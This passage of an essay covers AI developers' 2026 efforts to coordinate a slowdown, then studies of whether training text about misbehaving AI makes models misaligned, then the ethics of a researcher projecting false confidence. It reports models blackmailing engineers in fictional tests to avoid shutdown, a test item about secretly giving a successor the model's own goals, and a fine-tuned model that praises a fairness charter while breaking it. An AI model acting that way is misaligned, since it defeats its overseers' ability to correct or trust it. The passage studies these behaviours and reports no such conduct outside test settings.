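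The 0 for holding back alone may also be too low. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from them. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead without first trusting China. The same isn't true of one American company that slows down while its American rivals carry on, since American companies are usually only a few months apart.

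Repetition is another source of trust. Aumann's Nobel lecture explains how selfish players who meet repeatedly can come to cooperate, since anyone who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. This gives developers a reason to slow down in small steps. A company that delays one model by six weeks risks losing only that much time, and can speed up again if nobody follows. But a developer that might win the race outright needn't worry about what its rivals will do next time.

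### The July letter and the September pledges

On 28 July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had also signed. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or predict that anyone would.

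John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Two developers may both want to slow down and still race, because neither knows what the other wants. A public letter signed by people at both companies can correct this without anyone exaggerating.

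The letter seems to have worked on at least one reader, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it noticeably raised his hopes that humanity would survive, partly because he had learned that such a letter could attract so much support. The signatories' actions made him more optimistic without any of them having to project confidence.

In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). They called on developers to go further and set up a mutually agreed framework immediately.

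On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to keep it safe, and proposed giving outside evaluators the same sort of access to AI companies that employees have. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

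Some of their endorsements were much stronger evidence than others. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which a developer planning to race could write just as easily. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. That promise is stronger evidence, because evaluators might find something embarrassing. OpenAI had also paused training its most capable model for a little over two weeks that summer. But its own AI agents had been misbehaving, so the pause is better evidence of its worries than of its willingness to wait for rivals.

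Some of the obstacles were practical. Amodei wanted the government to exempt the companies from competition law, which might forbid rivals to agree on a slower pace. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, echoed Aumann's objection when he supported efforts to find mechanisms that would make the proposals "more than just talk".

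### What the companies offered in November

On 22 November Pachocki proposed one such mechanism. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he wants developers to measure their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published some of its own scores but did not name a first limit, and no company had signed a binding agreement. Developers would have to trust each other's figures or let outsiders audit them. Pachocki also conceded that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep to the limit and still rush to build more capable models.

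Amodei went further on 30 November, announcing that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

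The table sets out what each of these speakers added to his words, and how much of it a suspicious rival could check.

| Speaker | Statement | What came with it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company employees, July | The world may need a way to slow down | Their names and a request to the government | The names |
| Musk, September | Amodei is right | Nothing in the post itself | Nothing |
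| Altman, September | Developers need to pace the frontier | A promise to admit evaluators | Whatever the evaluators may report |
| Pachocki, November | Developers could agree on limits | A proposed measure and some OpenAI scores | The scores, if outsiders audit them |
| Amodei, November | Developers must slow down but shouldn't stop | A six-week delay, a 14-day wait and staff moves | Very little so far |

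Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises the last of these offers. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin, so Anthropic alone decides when the pause is over. Its products also kept appearing on schedule. But the post accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had mentioned one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The threat of punishment made Anthropic's claim more believable, though an evaluator inside the company would be better still.

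It is also hard to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called it substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. Anthropic had also been moving fast before it slowed down. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

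Google may not have slowed down at all. If Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) is right, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, had endorsed a slower pace in September. The releases didn't break any agreement, but only because the September endorsements contained no dates, limits or tests, and so gave rivals nothing to rely on.

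### What Amodei thinks is possible

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that the risks of building AI depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He adds that the right choices could make the risks very small. This claim is conditional and doesn't promise that everything will turn out well, but it is still strong, and Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

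The same essay is somewhat pessimistic about cooperation, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, partly because Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. If enough people accept that a pause is infeasible, few will work for one, so Haggstrom's worry about Aschenbrenner applies here too. But Amodei also thinks AI will bring great benefits and that developers can build it safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. So he might oppose a pause even if he expected everyone to keep to it.

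Amodei does not think companies will slow down enough voluntarily, so he wants Congress to pass a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A law with penalties would make racing less attractive, so developers would need less trust in each other to hold back. Critics quoted by Freedom Bunker object that established companies would help write such rules to keep out newcomers, and that Amodei offers no safeguard against the officials who enforce them. An American law also can't bind Chinese developers, although by ChinaTalk's estimates it might not need to.

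Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which it develops leading models responsibly and its rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei reports that other companies often became more interested in a practice after recruits who had turned them down said it had attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but thinks that by staying at the front, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Rivals can observe its new models much more easily than its restraint.

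A company that doesn't yet trust its rivals can still make a conditional promise. Tech Trenches mocks an earlier Anthropic pledge as one the company would never have to keep, because it applied only if every rival did the same. That criticism is fair if nobody can tell whether the rivals are complying. But if inspectors could confirm that they were, each developer could promise to hold back for as long as the others did, and none would risk ending up with 0. A chief executive could make that promise even if she thought the others would probably refuse.

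## Optimistic writing as training data for AI systems

A promise to slow down works by changing what rival developers expect of each other. Writing about AI could also affect whether a catastrophe happens without changing anybody's mind, because developers train AI systems on it. If stories and essays about treacherous AI make AI systems more treacherous, then perhaps public figures should publish a lot of hopeful writing instead.

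### How a story could become a behaviour

The suggested mechanism has four steps:

1. A developer trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. The collection includes novels, news reports and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off.
2. To predict such passages well, the model has to learn how an "AI" usually behaves in them, just as it learns how detectives behave in crime novels.
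3. In post-training, the developer trains the model to answer questions and carry out tasks as an AI assistant. What the model has learned about AIs in general now affects what it does itself.
4. So in a situation like the ones in the stories, it may do what the AI in the stories did.

Merton's bank failed because depositors believed the rumour that it was insolvent, but a prediction about AI can help bring itself about through training data even if no person believes it. A novelist who thinks AI is harmless can contribute to the problem by writing a convincing AI villain, if the novel is used to train AI systems.

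The name "self-fulfilling misalignment" comes from Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In March 2025, he argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (Turner, 2025) that a model trained to predict essays about AI having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals. He thought there was already good evidence that further training on a concentrated batch of such documents changes a model, but he wanted to know whether the effect stays strong when they are scattered through the pretraining data. He was less sure of the idea than his title suggests, and told Transformer for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

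### The same model with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran roughly the experiment Turner had asked for. They trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove nearly everything about AI, about 9 per cent of the documents. For the rest, they kept the ordinary text and added documents, written by other AI models, in which an AI behaves either well or badly. These made up about 1 per cent of the total in versions that received them throughout training, and about 0.1 per cent in versions that received them at the very end.

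To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The extra documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions, so good scores on those might only show that the model had seen something similar. The researchers therefore kept the other 1,503 questions out of the documents.

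The table shows how often each version chose the bad action. In the last column, the researchers had given the model ordinary post-training and told it that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text used in training | Questions covered by the documents | Questions kept out | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
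| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which extended to questions left out of the documents and persisted after post-training. Adding the text only at the end worked about as well, so a developer could improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

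The results for text about badly behaved AI are much less consistent. When Tice and colleagues spread it throughout training, the finished model chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did, 21 per cent of the time compared with 34. They suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model trained on plenty of it. But when they added the same kind of text at the end, the harm lasted.

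The ordinary model's 45 per cent is also less alarming than it looks. Picking at random would score 50 per cent, so the model may have been choosing almost at random. It was the version most influenced by the order of the two options. But 74 per cent is well above chance, so concentrated gloomy text can clearly affect a model's choices.

We can't tell from the experiment how much harm expert warnings do. The keyword filter removed neutral technical articles and company news along with science fiction and safety research, so any of these could account for the difference between 45 and 31 per cent. The researchers also had only enough resources to train each version once.

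Optimistic writing didn't protect the models for long. When the researchers trained them further on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, every version began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Hopeful fiction also had little effect. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, worked much less well than documents about high-stakes decisions.

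It is also unclear how much harmless further training weakens the effect. An earlier write-up of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that this training pushed models back towards their behaviour before post-training, but the later paper found no such reversion.

### What happened in larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partly failed replication. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI and a second on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then had training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning, but no safety training.

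On Tice's own questions, the three copies scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversation, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same on all but two tests. The good copy was less likely to blackmail someone, but the bad copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies had to carry out tasks, their scores did not differ significantly on average.

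Strangely, both the good and the bad copies did at least as well as the third on every conversation test. Perhaps training on any documents about AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent in a model, however the AI in them behaves. OpenAI's researchers cautioned that they had tried only one kind of document, and perhaps too little of it.

Anthropic's experience is more encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, some versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, did so up to 96 per cent of the time, but none has done so since Claude Haiku 4.5. The company credits documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how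 Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving admirably for the improvement.

Anthropic also blamed the original problem on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In a statement quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it said its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. *Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic checked this by running a reduced version of that post-training on a smaller model, where misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off.

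This is good evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining, but weaker evidence that it came from stories about AI, since the internet also contains many examples of people using threats to keep their jobs. Anthropic's researchers wrote only that Claude "most likely" learned it from science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). The remedy also involved more than optimistic stories. Anthropic said that demonstrations of good behaviour were not enough, and that teaching Claude *why* bad behaviour is wrong worked best.

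In September 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, tested how easily later training can undo the effects of this kind of text. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In later cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

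Changing 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheaper crew over the fair one cut this to 13 per cent. The altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so someone who only talked to it wouldn't have noticed the change. The researchers also trained another model by reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. This removed most of the effect when the model answered without reasoning first, but weakened it only slightly when the model reasoned first. Even when it reasoned, the model often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

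Baines and colleagues used public methods, and companies may have better ones. But a commercial developer can hardly guarantee that fewer than 2 per cent of its later examples reward the wrong thing.

### Would AI misbehave without the stories?

An AI system might learn to behave dangerously even if nobody had ever written about dangerous AI. Training it to complete long tasks might teach it that it can't complete them once somebody switches it off, that money and computing power help with almost any task, and that cheating sometimes earns the reward.

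One reader of Turner's post made this objection, expecting a system with superhuman abilities to rediscover such behaviour by itself. Turner replied that he worried training on text in which AIs deceive would make a model more likely to deceive, and that he wasn't relying on AI staying ignorant of deception. Both could be right, Turner about the next few models and his reader about much more capable ones.

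The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likewise considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. Tice's experiment supports this. Even the version of the model pretrained on almost no text about AI became misaligned after it was trained on harmful advice, so stories about AI can't have been necessary for the misalignment.

How much the text matters depends on how strong the other causes are. Let *t* be the chance that text alone would make a system dangerous, and *g* the chance that training for goals alone would. If the two are independent, then

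chance of a dangerous system = 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *g*)

Suppose better reading lowers *t* from 0.30 to 0.05. The chance of a dangerous system then falls from 0.37 to about 0.15 if *g* is 0.1, but only from 0.93 to about 0.91 if *g* is 0.9.

Even a delay could be valuable. Karnofsky hoped that safe systems of roughly human ability would help align more powerful ones, which they can't do if they are already treacherous. But they also can't do it if developers have filtered everything about how AI goes wrong out of their training data, because that is the problem they would be working on.

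An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train several large models from scratch, half of them on text with nothing about misbehaving AI, and then give them all the same long course of reinforcement learning on realistic tasks. It would test them repeatedly during that course, in situations that don't resemble the training text and that the models don't recognise as tests. If the filtered models stayed better behaved however long the training went on, text about misbehaving AI would affect whether AI becomes dangerous, but if they started better and ended up the same, it would affect only how soon it does.

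OpenAI's experiment is a rough version of this, and the gap mostly closed. But all three copies had the same ordinary pretraining, which included the stories, so the experiment can't show how a model trained without those stories would have turned out.

### Does this help the case for sounding confident?

Even if the text turns out to matter a great deal, this doesn't give public figures a reason to say that success is likely, because developers can choose their models' training data. For the versions with late additions, Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI, or roughly 75,000 essays of 5,000 words. Developers can generate that much text with software, which is far more than a handful of optimistic scientists could write.

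A confident forecast also has the wrong content. The documents that worked described an AI that could have done something harmful and chose not to, but "Humanity will probably avert catastrophe" doesn't describe an AI's behaviour. A writer who gives humanity a one-in-five chance of averting catastrophe could write many scenes of AIs behaving admirably without hiding her estimate, since fiction doesn't claim that its events are likely.

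This method also passes the disclosure test. Tice and colleagues published their documents and Anthropic announced what it was doing, and neither effort depended on the public believing anything false.

### Should people stop publishing warnings?

Another reader asked Turner to rule out keeping gloomy opinions off the internet as a remedy, fearing that people would use his argument to blame "silly doomers" for the danger they were describing. Turner at first declined, saying that it was an empirical question and that public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and most developers did nothing about it. He later added a disclaimer, headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", in which he said that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions and that self-censorship would make no real difference among trillions of other tokens.

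A third reader defended the warnings by considering three possibilities:

1. Ordinary human text almost never makes AI dangerous. Then the warnings did negligible harm.
2. Ordinary human text can make AI dangerous even without the warnings. Then developers need to know this, and somebody has to tell them.
3. Ordinary human text is safe *except* for writing about dangerous AI. Only then would it have been better for nobody to write any. But since *2001: A Space Odyssey* and many other such stories already exist, developers need the warning here as well.

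This oversimplifies a little, because harm could grow with the amount of text, so each new essay might add to it slightly. But the harm from one essay would be minute, and a developer could prevent it by leaving the essay out of the training data. If experts hide their views, the harm would fall on people, since developers may then choose methods that are too weak for the problem.

If the pessimists had kept quiet, the remedy would also have been harder to find, because Tice and colleagues would have had far less to work with. They based their test questions on published writing about how AI might go wrong, including blog posts from safety researchers and the scenario *AI 2027*. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI started from those questions.

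Writers who are still worried can ask the programs that collect training data to skip their pages, which people can still read, though not every program will comply. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may still be worthwhile for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when someone is watching it. A developer can remove these accounts from its own training data and leave them online for other researchers.

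## A speaker who gives success one chance in five: which sentences are honest?

Unlike a developer who trains a model on hopeful stories that nobody has to believe, a scientist who addresses the public wants to be believed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity will avert an AI catastrophe. She is about to speak at a public meeting and wants her listeners to help, which she thinks they are more likely to do if they are hopeful. She doesn't run a company or have a central bank behind her, so she can't bring about success by promising it. What can she honestly say?

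### Lying, deceiving and degrees of belief

Philosophers traditionally say that a person lies if she states something she believes to be false and intends her listener to believe it. Some drop the second condition, because a witness can lie under oath even if he knows that everyone in court has seen a film that disproves his testimony.

To deceive someone is to give them a false belief on purpose, and a speaker can do this without lying. *It Might Become True* (Helgason and Effron, 2022) gives the example of Bill Clinton's claim that "there is not a sexual relationship" between him and Monica Lewinsky. The claim was literally true because the relationship had ended, but many people took him to mean that there had never been one.

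Both definitions treat belief as something a person either has or lacks. The researcher gives success a 20 per cent chance, so she doesn't flatly believe that humanity will fail. Would she be lying if she said "we will succeed"? Suppose a mechanic thinks a car's brakes have a 20 per cent chance of lasting the journey and tells the driver, "They'll last." He doesn't flatly believe they will fail either, but most people would say he lied. So it seems enough that he thinks his statement is more likely false than true.

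Even requiring speakers to think a sentence more likely true than false is too lenient. A mechanic who gives the brakes a 55 per cent chance of lasting could say "they'll last", but that conveys far more confidence than the mechanic has, and the driver would never set off knowing the number. A better test for forecasts is whether the credence listeners will take from the sentence roughly matches the speaker's own.

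This rule must also require the speaker not to misstate what she thinks. Suppose the listeners put the chance of success at 0.05, distrust experts, and move only halfway towards any figure they hear. If the researcher says 0.20, they end up at 0.125. If she says 0.35, they end up at 0.20, which is what she believes. She has then given them an accurate view of the danger by lying about her own estimate. But this works only while they don't know she is doing it, and a journalist who takes her at her word will print 0.35.

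### Her credence before she speaks and after

Suppose a librarian says in a silent reading room, "Somebody is talking in here." Her statement was false until she spoke, but nobody would call it a lie, because she knew that saying it would make it true. For the same reason, the researcher may take into account the effect of her own speech. Oesterheld and colleagues use this standard when they call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes given that she has made it.

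So the credence that counts is the one she has after allowing for her speech. Suppose she says "we will probably succeed" and her listeners hear this as 0.90. On the straight-line response curve, the result depends on the pull *a* and on how listeners understand "probably":

| Listeners hear "probably" as | Pull (*a*) | Chance after the statement | Is success now more likely than not? | Overstatement |
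|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.41 | No | 49 points |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.62 | Yes | 28 points |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.32 | No | 28 points |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.44 | No | 16 points |

With a pull of 0.3, the sentence is false even after it has had its full effect. With a pull of 0.6 and listeners who take it to mean 0.90, the chance of success rises to 0.62, so the sentence comes true because success is now more likely than not. She hasn't lied, but she has misled her listeners by 28 points, and if she foresaw this and wanted it, she has deceived them.

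The sentence comes true in that case only because listeners take it to mean more than it literally does. If they took "probably" to mean 0.60, the chance would rise only to 0.44 and the sentence would be false. She also can't correct the misunderstanding afterwards and keep the benefit. If she explains that she meant 0.62, and they believe her, the chance falls to 0.45. If she then corrects the figure to 0.45, the chance falls to 0.35, and further corrections bring it back towards 0.20.

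She doesn't know the value of *a* either. Suppose she thinks the speech is equally likely to have a pull of 0.6 and to have none. Success would then have a chance of 0.62 or 0.20, and her credence should be the average, 0.41. She can't honestly say "probably" just because success would be probable if the speech worked. A single speech is also likely to have a much smaller pull. If *a* is 0.01, speaking raises her credence only from 0.20 to 0.207, so it hardly matters which of the two she reports.

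### Backing a project without predicting success

Perhaps the researcher can show her support without making a forecast. In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, recalls asking volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". At first she thought they had misunderstood what beliefs are. She later decided that people use the word "belief" for two different things, and that both are useful.

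On her account, a prediction is like a bet on something the belief doesn't affect, whereas "believing in" something is more like contributing to a fundraiser, which may succeed because enough people contribute. Her example is Bob, who puts a great deal into launching a bakery and will probably keep going through hard times, although he won't be too surprised if it fails. "I believe in this bakery" means roughly that the speaker is investing in it and expects further investment to do good. We can measure Bob's prediction with a probability, but his commitment is better measured by how much he would give up before quitting.

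Salamon separates targets from predictions in her own work. She may aim to finish a difficult e-mail in three hours while predicting that it will take longer. The target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence. She needed about 20 hours of playing difficult games to learn how to try her hardest to win when she expected to lose. She doesn't claim to know how well this works for teams.

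The researcher could therefore say "I believe in this work" while giving it a 0.20 chance of success. But the statement still implies that more work would help. If she thinks extra funding would raise the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.25, she can honestly ask for it. If she thinks the funding would make no difference, she is misleading her audience, even if she never mentions the odds.

Yudkowsky's maxim is that beliefs are for being true, and that a person who needs something good to happen should use a plan. It directly opposes raising one's credence in order to work harder. It leaves Salamon's proposal mostly intact, since believing in a bakery is closer to having a plan than to making a prediction. The maxim does seem harsh on James's climber if only a false belief would steady his legs.

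It also covers only a person's own beliefs. The researcher could follow it strictly, keep her credence at 0.20, and still tell her audience that the chance of success is 0.90 as part of a plan. To rule that out, she has to accept, as Yudkowsky does, that the purpose of other people's beliefs is also to be true.

The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a way to act confidently without a false belief. In "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004), he compares hope with precaution. A cautious person may plan as if a repair will cost more than she expects, without changing her estimate. Similarly, a hopeful person acts as if what she wants has a good chance of happening, even though she doesn't believe it does. Pettit thinks this keeps people steady, because someone who adjusted her effort to every piece of good or bad news would keep losing heart.

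Hope of this kind needs limits, or it leads to the same mistakes as a false belief. Suppose a backup plan costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of damage if the main plan failed. With a 0.80 chance of failure, it saves $8 million on average and is worth buying. Someone who acts as if the chance of failure were 0.40 would value it at $4 million and turn it down. The researcher should use her real odds when she chooses between plans, and Pettit's hope when she carries one out. She can also recommend hope to her audience openly by saying "let's work as if we had a good chance," which proposes a way of working without predicting success.

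### Exaggeration as a pledge

A defender could reply that an exaggerated forecast can sometimes secure cooperation that a modest one can't. Suppose four scientists are thinking of leaving their jobs to start a laboratory. It has a 65 per cent chance of success if they all stay and almost none if anybody leaves, and each will join only if she thinks success is more likely than not. If each thinks that any given colleague has a 90 per cent chance of staying, she puts the chance of success at 0.65 × 0.90³, or 47 per cent, and declines. If she thinks it's 95 per cent, the chance of success rises to 56 per cent, and she joins. Each scientist who says "I'm certain we'll succeed" stakes some of her reputation on the laboratory, which gives the others a reason to trust that she won't leave.

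This may well work, and the four friends may all know that nobody means it literally. But each could get the same result by promising to stay for two years or signing a contract, because her colleagues need to know whether she will leave. Her claim to be certain adds nothing they can use, and it can mislead outsiders, such as a charity deciding whether to fund them.

### Can encouragement work if people know why they are getting it?

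The disclosure test comes from Salamon's essay. She describes the head of a small company who wants employees to work hard in return for a share of its future profits. If he exaggerates the company's prospects, they will stop working hard as soon as they notice, but if his plan is really worth their effort, he loses nothing when they see why he is enthusiastic about it. Salamon suspects that people who prize accurate predictions are often too harsh on leaders who rally others behind a good plan and too lenient with leaders who deceive.

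Failing the test shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily that the speaker has lied. A teacher might tell a proud pupil "this book may be too hard for you" and believe it, but say it only to provoke him into reading the book. If he knew this, he might put it down. She has manipulated him a little without saying anything she disbelieves.

Medicine offers some evidence on whether an effect that depends on belief can survive disclosure. Researchers have given people placebos, treatments with no active ingredient, and told them so. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials of these open placebos, with 4,648 participants. Most trials compared the placebo with no treatment. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations, with the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

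| Group of trials or outcomes | Average benefit | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Outcomes people reported themselves | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes (bodily or behavioural) | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
| Placebo with an encouraging explanation | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Placebo without one | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

A benefit of 0.35 means that a typical person who took an open placebo did better than about 64 per cent of the comparison group. So people can apparently benefit from a treatment they know is inert. In most of the trials, though, staff also gave them a reason to expect improvement, usually by explaining that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body responds automatically, that a positive attitude isn't necessary, and that it is important to keep taking the pills. Placebos given without such encouragement had no clear effect, but only eight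 comparisons tested this, and the difference between placebos with and without encouragement could be chance.

The researcher has more reason to worry about the objective outcomes, on which open placebos made no detectable difference, because averting a catastrophe is an objective outcome. People who know they were treated may report feeling better out of politeness, and people who know they got nothing may be disappointed. If open encouragement works the same way, her listeners may leave the meeting feeling better but do no more than before.

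Disclosure may not be the cause of this. Fendel and colleagues point out that deceptive placebos in clinical trials also have a smaller effect on what observers rate, 0.13, than on what patients report, 0.26, although both effects are significant. The trials of open placebos were mostly small, and only two of the 60 had a low risk of bias. Earlier reviews of patients with a diagnosed condition found benefits of 0.72 and 0.88, while the new figure for such patients is 0.47. Open placebos also don't always make people feel better. In *The effect of open-label placebo on anxiety, cortisol, and pain levels*, a pilot trial, 47 children had a blood test, some after drinking a juice they knew was a placebo. The juice made no significant difference to their pain, anxiety or level of a stress hormone.

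These trials are weak evidence about speeches, because they tested pills and didn't ask people to cooperate on anything. At most, they show that a pill can still affect how people feel when they are told the truth about it. They also suggest an honest way to encourage an audience. The researcher could say that she isn't optimistic, but that people who keep their spirits up tend to carry on for longer. She would need evidence for that claim about persistence.

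### Why the confident sentence may seem more honest than it is

Helgason and Effron give a reason to distrust the common feeling that a leader's "we will succeed" isn't really a lie if it may yet come true. They begin with Elizabeth Holmes, who raised more than $700 million for her company Theranos by claiming to have a blood-testing technology that didn't exist. She had said that an entrepreneur must be ready to fail a thousand times and get it right on the next attempt. Even if she was certain that the technology would exist eventually, her claim to have it was false when she took the money.

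In six experiments with 3,607 people, the two psychologists told participants that a statement was false and asked how unethical it would be to make it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some had first considered how the statement might become true in the future. For example, a friend lists financial modelling as a skill on his CV, although he has no experience of it. Participants in one group then read that he *could* gain some if he took a summer course. Here are the average ratings:

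| False statements | Participants | After imagining them come true | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for household products | 276 | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Skills on a friend's CV | 447 | 62.4 | 67.0 |
| Political claims | 735 | 67.0 | 75.4 |
| Political claims, where the comparison group imagined a different future | 803 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Political claims, where participants wrote their own reasons | 599 | 66.6 | 73.8 |
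| Political claims, where participants first rated their literal truth | 747 | 50.4 | 51.6 |

In the first five experiments, imagining that a falsehood might come true made it seem 4 to 8 points less wrong. In the last, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. That result may be a fluke, or people may be less forgiving after they have thought about whether a statement is literally true.

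In the product experiment, participants told fact from falsehood 88 per cent of the time, and imagining the future made no detectable difference to this, so they hadn't simply come to believe the falsehoods. Helgason and Effron think that imagining the future makes a statement's gist seem truer, even to people who know that its details are wrong. The friend, for example, has no experience of financial modelling but begins to seem like someone who could do it.

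People were also more forgiving when the imagined future suited their politics. In the experiment with 735 Americans, the ratings fell by about 11 points when it did and by 6 or 7 when it didn't. According to London Business School, where both researchers worked, prompting participants to think carefully before judging didn't remove the effect.

The defence of projecting confidence encourages us to do what the participants did. We hear that a scientist doubts success, we imagine her speech inspiring people until they succeed, and her statement starts to seem acceptable. Almost everyone wants that future, whatever their politics, so the effect could be near its strongest here. If so, we would find her statement acceptable whether or not it was honest, and our reaction is poor evidence of its honesty.

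A defender can object that these were falsehoods about the present, which no later event could make true, whereas "we will succeed" is about the future and could still come true. But a speaker who says it also tells listeners that she expects success. That is false when she says it, and it stays false even if humanity does succeed. Similarly, a gambler who tells his friends that a long shot is certain to win has misled them about what he believes, even if he gets lucky.

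The defence still has its other arguments after these experiments. A difference of 4 to 8 points is modest, and participants still thought the falsehoods were fairly unethical. A careful person could also reason about the effects of confident speech and conclude that it is acceptable, but she would need to do that reasoning rather than rely on her intuition about the case.

### Six sentences

The table shows whether each of six sentences would be honest coming from the researcher, whose credence in success is 0.20. It covers only honesty, so someone who thinks the stakes excuse a lie could agree with every verdict and still choose a dishonest sentence.

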